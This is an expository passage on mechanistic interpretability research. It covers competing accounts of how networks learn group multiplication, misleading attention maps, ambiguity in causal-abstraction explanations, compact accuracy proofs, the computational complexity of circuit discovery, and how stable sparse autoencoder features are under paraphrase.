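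In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed an algorithm that uses representations, which assign a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to doing the shuffles in sequence. The five-by-five grids from the discussion of shortcuts are an example. To test a candidate answer c for the combination of shuffles a and b, the network in effect multiplies the matrices for a, b and the reverse of c, then adds up the diagonal entries. With the grids, this total is the number of objects that end up where they started. It is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other, since a shuffle that moves anything moves at least two objects. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method reduces to the Clock.

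*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) gives the rival account. A coset is a set of shuffles that share some feature, such as sending the object in place 1 to place 4. In this account, each neuron responds only to such features.

Suppose a neuron receives j if shuffle a sends the object in place 1 to place j, and −i if shuffle b sends the object in place i to place 4. Its total input is zero exactly when i equals j, meaning that a followed by b takes the object from place 1 to place 4. Neurons like this could check the answer one feature at a time, without multiplying matrices.

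The coset and representation accounts overlap. Mathematicians can split any function of a shuffle into components, one for each basic ("irreducible") representation, much as they split a sound into frequencies. A function that depends only on where one object goes has two components, its average and one other. A neuron that behaves as the coset account describes will therefore also appear to specialise in a single representation. The reverse does not hold, because a neuron could combine the destinations of all five objects in different proportions and still use only that representation. Evidence that neurons specialise in one representation therefore fits both accounts, while evidence that they are constant on cosets is more specific.

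Training theory explains the part that the accounts share. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that an idealised form of training drives each neuron in a two-layer network towards a single irreducible representation. Such neurons were therefore to be expected whichever account of the remaining steps is correct.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tries to combine the two accounts. It also points out that the neuron pattern in the coset account guarantees correct answers only under several further conditions, so a description can be accurate about every neuron without explaining why the network gets the right answer. Stander and colleagues did not check how far their networks met these conditions.

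### Attention maps that show nothing

Looking at one part of a network can also mislead if other parts compensate for it. In 2023, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues showed this for brackets of several kinds, nested to a limited depth. The familiar way to check such brackets is to use a stack, which matches each closing bracket to the most recent bracket still open. A researcher might therefore expect attention to focus on that open bracket, and treat an attention map that shows this as evidence of a stack.

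Wen and colleagues proved that the attention pattern in one layer can be close to random while the network still solves the task. For example, suppose an earlier layer has computed the depth of every bracket. The next layer can assign a vector to each combination of kind and depth, adding it for an opening bracket and subtracting it for a closing one. If attention gives every position the same weight, each matched pair cancels and the total records only the brackets that are still open, which are the contents of the stack. For "( [ ]", the square brackets cancel, leaving the round one, so the network can predict ")".

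In the same experiments, ordinary training also produced networks that solved the task with very different attention patterns. This is a reason to be cautious about attention maps elsewhere, including those that matched pointer doubling in k-hop lookup.

### Several explanations for one network

Even complete access to a small network may not be enough to identify one explanation of how it works. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on logical functions and searched exhaustively for explanations that met the usual standards. They found that different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single part could be interpreted in different ways. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and tried to match them to the network, several algorithms fitted, and one algorithm could fit in several places.

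Some of the ambiguity about which algorithm a network implements comes from the small number of inputs it accepts. Take a network that computes the exclusive or of two bits using two units. The first unit is active if at least one bit is 1, the second is active if both are, and the output is the first minus the second. This network can be described as evaluating "a or b, but not both", or as counting the 1s and checking whether the count is exactly one. Both descriptions assign the same values to the two units on all four inputs, so no intervention on those units can distinguish them. The descriptions suggest different procedures for longer strings, but this network accepts only two bits. An algorithm usually means a procedure for inputs of many sizes, and a network of fixed size may not determine how its computation extends to other sizes.

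Ambiguity also arises because researchers can choose how an algorithm's variables correspond to the network's activations. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing such a correspondence by changing the activations that supposedly hold a variable and checking whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a correspondence that passes this test exists between any network and any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. In one of their experiments, randomly initialised language models passed the test perfectly on a language task they could not perform.

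An intervention test can support an algorithm that the network does not implement if the mapping between activations and the algorithm's variables is flexible enough. Activations usually differ for every input, so such a mapping can recover the input from an activation, run the algorithm on it, and select a replacement activation that produces the required output. The mapping then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Researchers commonly avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, but that assumes the network stores its variables linearly, which may be false. Evidence from interventions is therefore convincing only relative to a stated limit on the mapping, just as a probe's success is weaker evidence when the probe itself is powerful.

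### Turning an explanation into a proof

One way to penalise complicated explanations is to measure how much computation they save. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. We can prove such a bound without understanding the network by running it on every possible input. If we understand how it works, a much shorter calculation should cover many inputs at once.

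Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers without feedforward networks to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so for the inputs 10, 12, 11 and 5, about 73% of the attention goes to 12. Three 11s together would get less attention than one 12. If every network followed this rule exactly, two short calculations, one for attention and one for copying, would cover all 16.8 million inputs.

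Real weights follow the rule only approximately. For anything the explanation leaves out, the proof has to assume the worst possible values. The researchers compared 102 ways of doing this, including:

| Proof | Calculations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Separate attention from copying | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
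| Also use the rule for attention | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ | 34.9% |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks. The unexplained dimensions are the numbers one would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour, given the structure the proof assumes. For a black box, they are the 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers.

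The proof in the second row considers only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the right answer scores higher than each smaller number separately, it also scores higher than a mixture of them. This restriction reduces the calculation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

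A proof is evidence of understanding when it is short and guarantees high accuracy. Shortness alone is not enough, since a proof that accuracy is at least zero needs no calculation. Gross and colleagues found that proofs based on more understanding tended to be shorter. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees were higher for networks whose attention followed the simple rule more closely, so the guarantee tests the explanation as well as the network.

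A low guarantee is harder to interpret. The proofs in the last two rows of the table cover the same networks and take about the same amount of computation, but the last proof's guarantee loses more from combining worst cases that cannot occur together. A related problem arises when an explanation replaces several matrices with simpler ones. Each replacement may introduce only a small error, and in the actual network these errors mostly don't add up. Unless the researchers can explain why, the proof has to assume that they do, and the guarantee can fall to almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. If so, a largely correct account of a deep network might still give no useful guarantee.

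A high accuracy guarantee shows that the structure used in the proof is present in the weights and is enough to produce accurate answers, but it doesn't establish that the explanation is unique either. Different short proofs might rely on different structure, just as different fast methods can match the same convergence rate in linear regression. Still, the method closes the loophole that Sutter and colleagues identified, because a mapping that itself contains the whole algorithm would make the proof longer.

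### How hard circuits are to find

All these tests need a candidate explanation. One way to find it is circuit discovery, the search for a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) used complexity theory to study how the work of this search grows with network size in networks consisting only of feedforward layers.

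A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output when researchers switch off all the others. Deciding whether one exists below a given size is NP-complete, even for a single input. If P differs from NP, as most researchers believe, no polynomial-time method can decide this for every network. Requiring the circuit to work on every possible input appears to make the problem harder. Limiting the network to a few layers doesn't remove the difficulty, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation. They obtained similar results for finding small sets of neurons whose removal or patching changes the output.

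Checking whether an explanation is unique is hard as well. Counting the sufficient circuits belongs to a class of problems believed to be harder than NP. A set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit would avoid some of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found, but finding a small set of this kind is also NP-hard.

Less ambitious questions can be easy to answer, such as how to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential to it. Suppose researchers take a single input and switch off the network's neurons one at a time, in any order. If the output is different once all of them are off, it must change from the original at some step. The neurons still on just before that step form a sufficient circuit, and the neuron switched off at that step is essential to it. Researchers can find such a step among 512 neurons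 in nine tests by repeatedly halving the range. However, the circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons and may fail on other inputs.

Adolfi and colleagues use the computational complexity of finding circuits to explain the mixed results of automated circuit discovery. A popular method tests a network's components one at a time and removes those whose removal has little effect. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. They also suggest that it is harder to find a circuit that works for all inputs than one that works for a single input, which helps explain why circuits that look right on a test set often fail on other inputs.

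These theorems have the same limitation as worst-case bounds on transformers. They show that some networks are hard to analyse, but not that trained networks are among them. Nanda and colleagues explained their network without searching through all 2⁵¹² sets of neurons, because they could use its periodic structure to decide where to look. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier, but think the evidence so far is against it. For single inputs, researchers could also translate many of these questions into logical satisfiability, an NP-complete problem that existing programs often solve well in practice.

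The difficulty can also depend on one quantity that happens to be small. Adolfi and colleagues show that testing a network's robustness to every combination of removals from a chosen set is feasible if the set is small. Rangamani's six frequencies have only 64 combinations, so one could test them all and would find that the frequencies back one another up. After finding a circuit, someone still has to work out what its neurons compute to identify the algorithm.

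### Explanations drawn from a substitute network

Researchers often interpret a substitute for a large language model instead of the model itself. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from a small number of active features, which are easier to label than neurons. A transcoder does the same for the output of a feedforward layer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) criticises checking these substitutes only on ordinary text.

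One study compared the 20 strongest features before and after paraphrasing a sentence. With GPT-2's autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym could leave only eight or nine of the 20 in the worst layer, and rewriting the whole sentence could leave about two. GPT-2's transcoder was more stable, keeping about 16 after a synonym replacement and 11 after a full rewrite. In one example, an auditor would see features about growing a pathogen in one version of a sentence and about workplace culture in another, although both versions had the same meaning.

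Some of this instability comes from the language model itself. Single-word synonyms changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases, and an accurate substitute should reflect that. Ladner and Althoff point out that stable features would not prove accuracy either, because a substitute whose features never changed would be stable but useless. They therefore use formal verification to bound how far the substitute's output can differ from the original layer's over a region of similar inputs. The bounds were larger in later layers. Retraining GPT-2's autoencoder to reduce the bound lowered it by about 90% in the layer they tested, but they could still guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would survive a paraphrase.

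These guarantees cover one layer at a time because the verification methods cannot yet handle a full language model. They also concern only outputs, so a transcoder could match a feedforward layer's output exactly on every input and still compute it by different steps.
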